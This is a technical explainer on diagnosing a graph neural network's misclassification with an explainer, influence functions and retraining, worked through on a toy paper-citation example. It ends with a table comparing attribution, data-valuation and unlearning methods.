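An explainer and an influence function are most useful together when a network makes a mistake and nobody knows why. Suppose a simple network classifies papers as "neural networks" or "theory" using only the word "kernel". It scores each paper by counting how many of the papers in its neighbourhood, including the paper itself, contain the word, then multiplying the count by a parameter $w$. A positive score means "neural networks" and a negative score means "theory".

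There are two training papers. Paper m has a count of 2 and the label "neural networks", for which the target is 1. Paper n has a count of 1 and the label "theory", for which the target is −1. Least squares gives

$$w=\frac{2\cdot 1+1\cdot(-1)}{2^2+1^2}=0.2.$$

Test paper p is about theory. It doesn't contain "kernel", but it cites paper q, which does. Its score is therefore 0.2, and the network wrongly classifies it as "neural networks". The mistake can be traced and repaired as follows:

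1. **Find the evidence in the input.** Deleting the link from p to q lowers the score from 0.2 to 0, while deleting p's other links changes nothing. The network is relying on the word "kernel" in q. But the citation is genuine, and deleting it would do nothing for other theory papers whose neighbours contain the word.
2. **Find the training data behind it.** The gradients are $2(0.4-1)=-1.2$ for m and $1(0.2+1)=1.2$ for n, and the Hessian is 5. Removing m should therefore lower $w$ by 0.24, while removing n should raise it by 0.24. Paper m taught the network to associate "kernel" with neural networks, although no path connects m to p.
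3. **Inspect that data.** Someone reads m and finds that it is a theory paper with the wrong label. If the label had been right, changing it would have corrupted the data, and the better repair would have been to add more training papers or more informative features.
4. **Make the repair and retrain.** With the corrected label, $w=(-2-1)/5=-0.6$. The score for p becomes −0.6, and the network now classifies it correctly.

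Retraining matters because the influence estimate could have been misleading. The estimate of $w$ after removing m is −0.04, but retraining on n alone gives −1. The estimate after relabelling m, −0.6, is exact because a new label changes the gradient of a squared loss but not the Hessian.

A correct prediction for p isn't enough to show that the repair was good, because the search aimed to change that prediction. The engineers should also test the retrained network on labelled papers not used in the search. With a GCN, they should repeat the training with several random seeds and compare the result with the effect of equally large random changes to the data. DeGLIF automates much of steps 2 and 4 for many labels at once, but it skips the inspection in step 3.

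The table below matches each task with a method. The times come from different studies and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the network make this prediction? | Input×Gradient or GNNExplainer | Network and input | Under a second per prediction | Delete the highlighted parts and compare with random deletions |
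| What would change the prediction? | Counterfactual input edit | Network and input | One search per prediction | Run the edited input and make sure the edit is possible |
| Which training labels are wrong? | Influence on clean nodes, as in DeGLIF | Network, training data and some clean labels | About a minute on Cora | Inspect the flagged nodes, correct them and retrain |
| Which edges harm the network? | Influence on validation loss | Network, training graph and validation labels | 25 seconds for every edge in Cora with SGC | Retrain and compare with random deletions |
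| What is a group of training nodes worth? | Retraining on many subsets | Training data | Tens of thousands of training runs | Remove the group and retrain |
| How can a person's data be deleted? | Retraining, or a certified update if retraining costs too much | Training data, plus the network for an update | 6 seconds to retrain on Cora, 56 on CS | Attack the network and compare with a retrained one |
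| What caused this mistake? | Explainer, then influence, then retraining | Network, input and training data | The three steps combined | Test on labelled nodes that played no part in the search |
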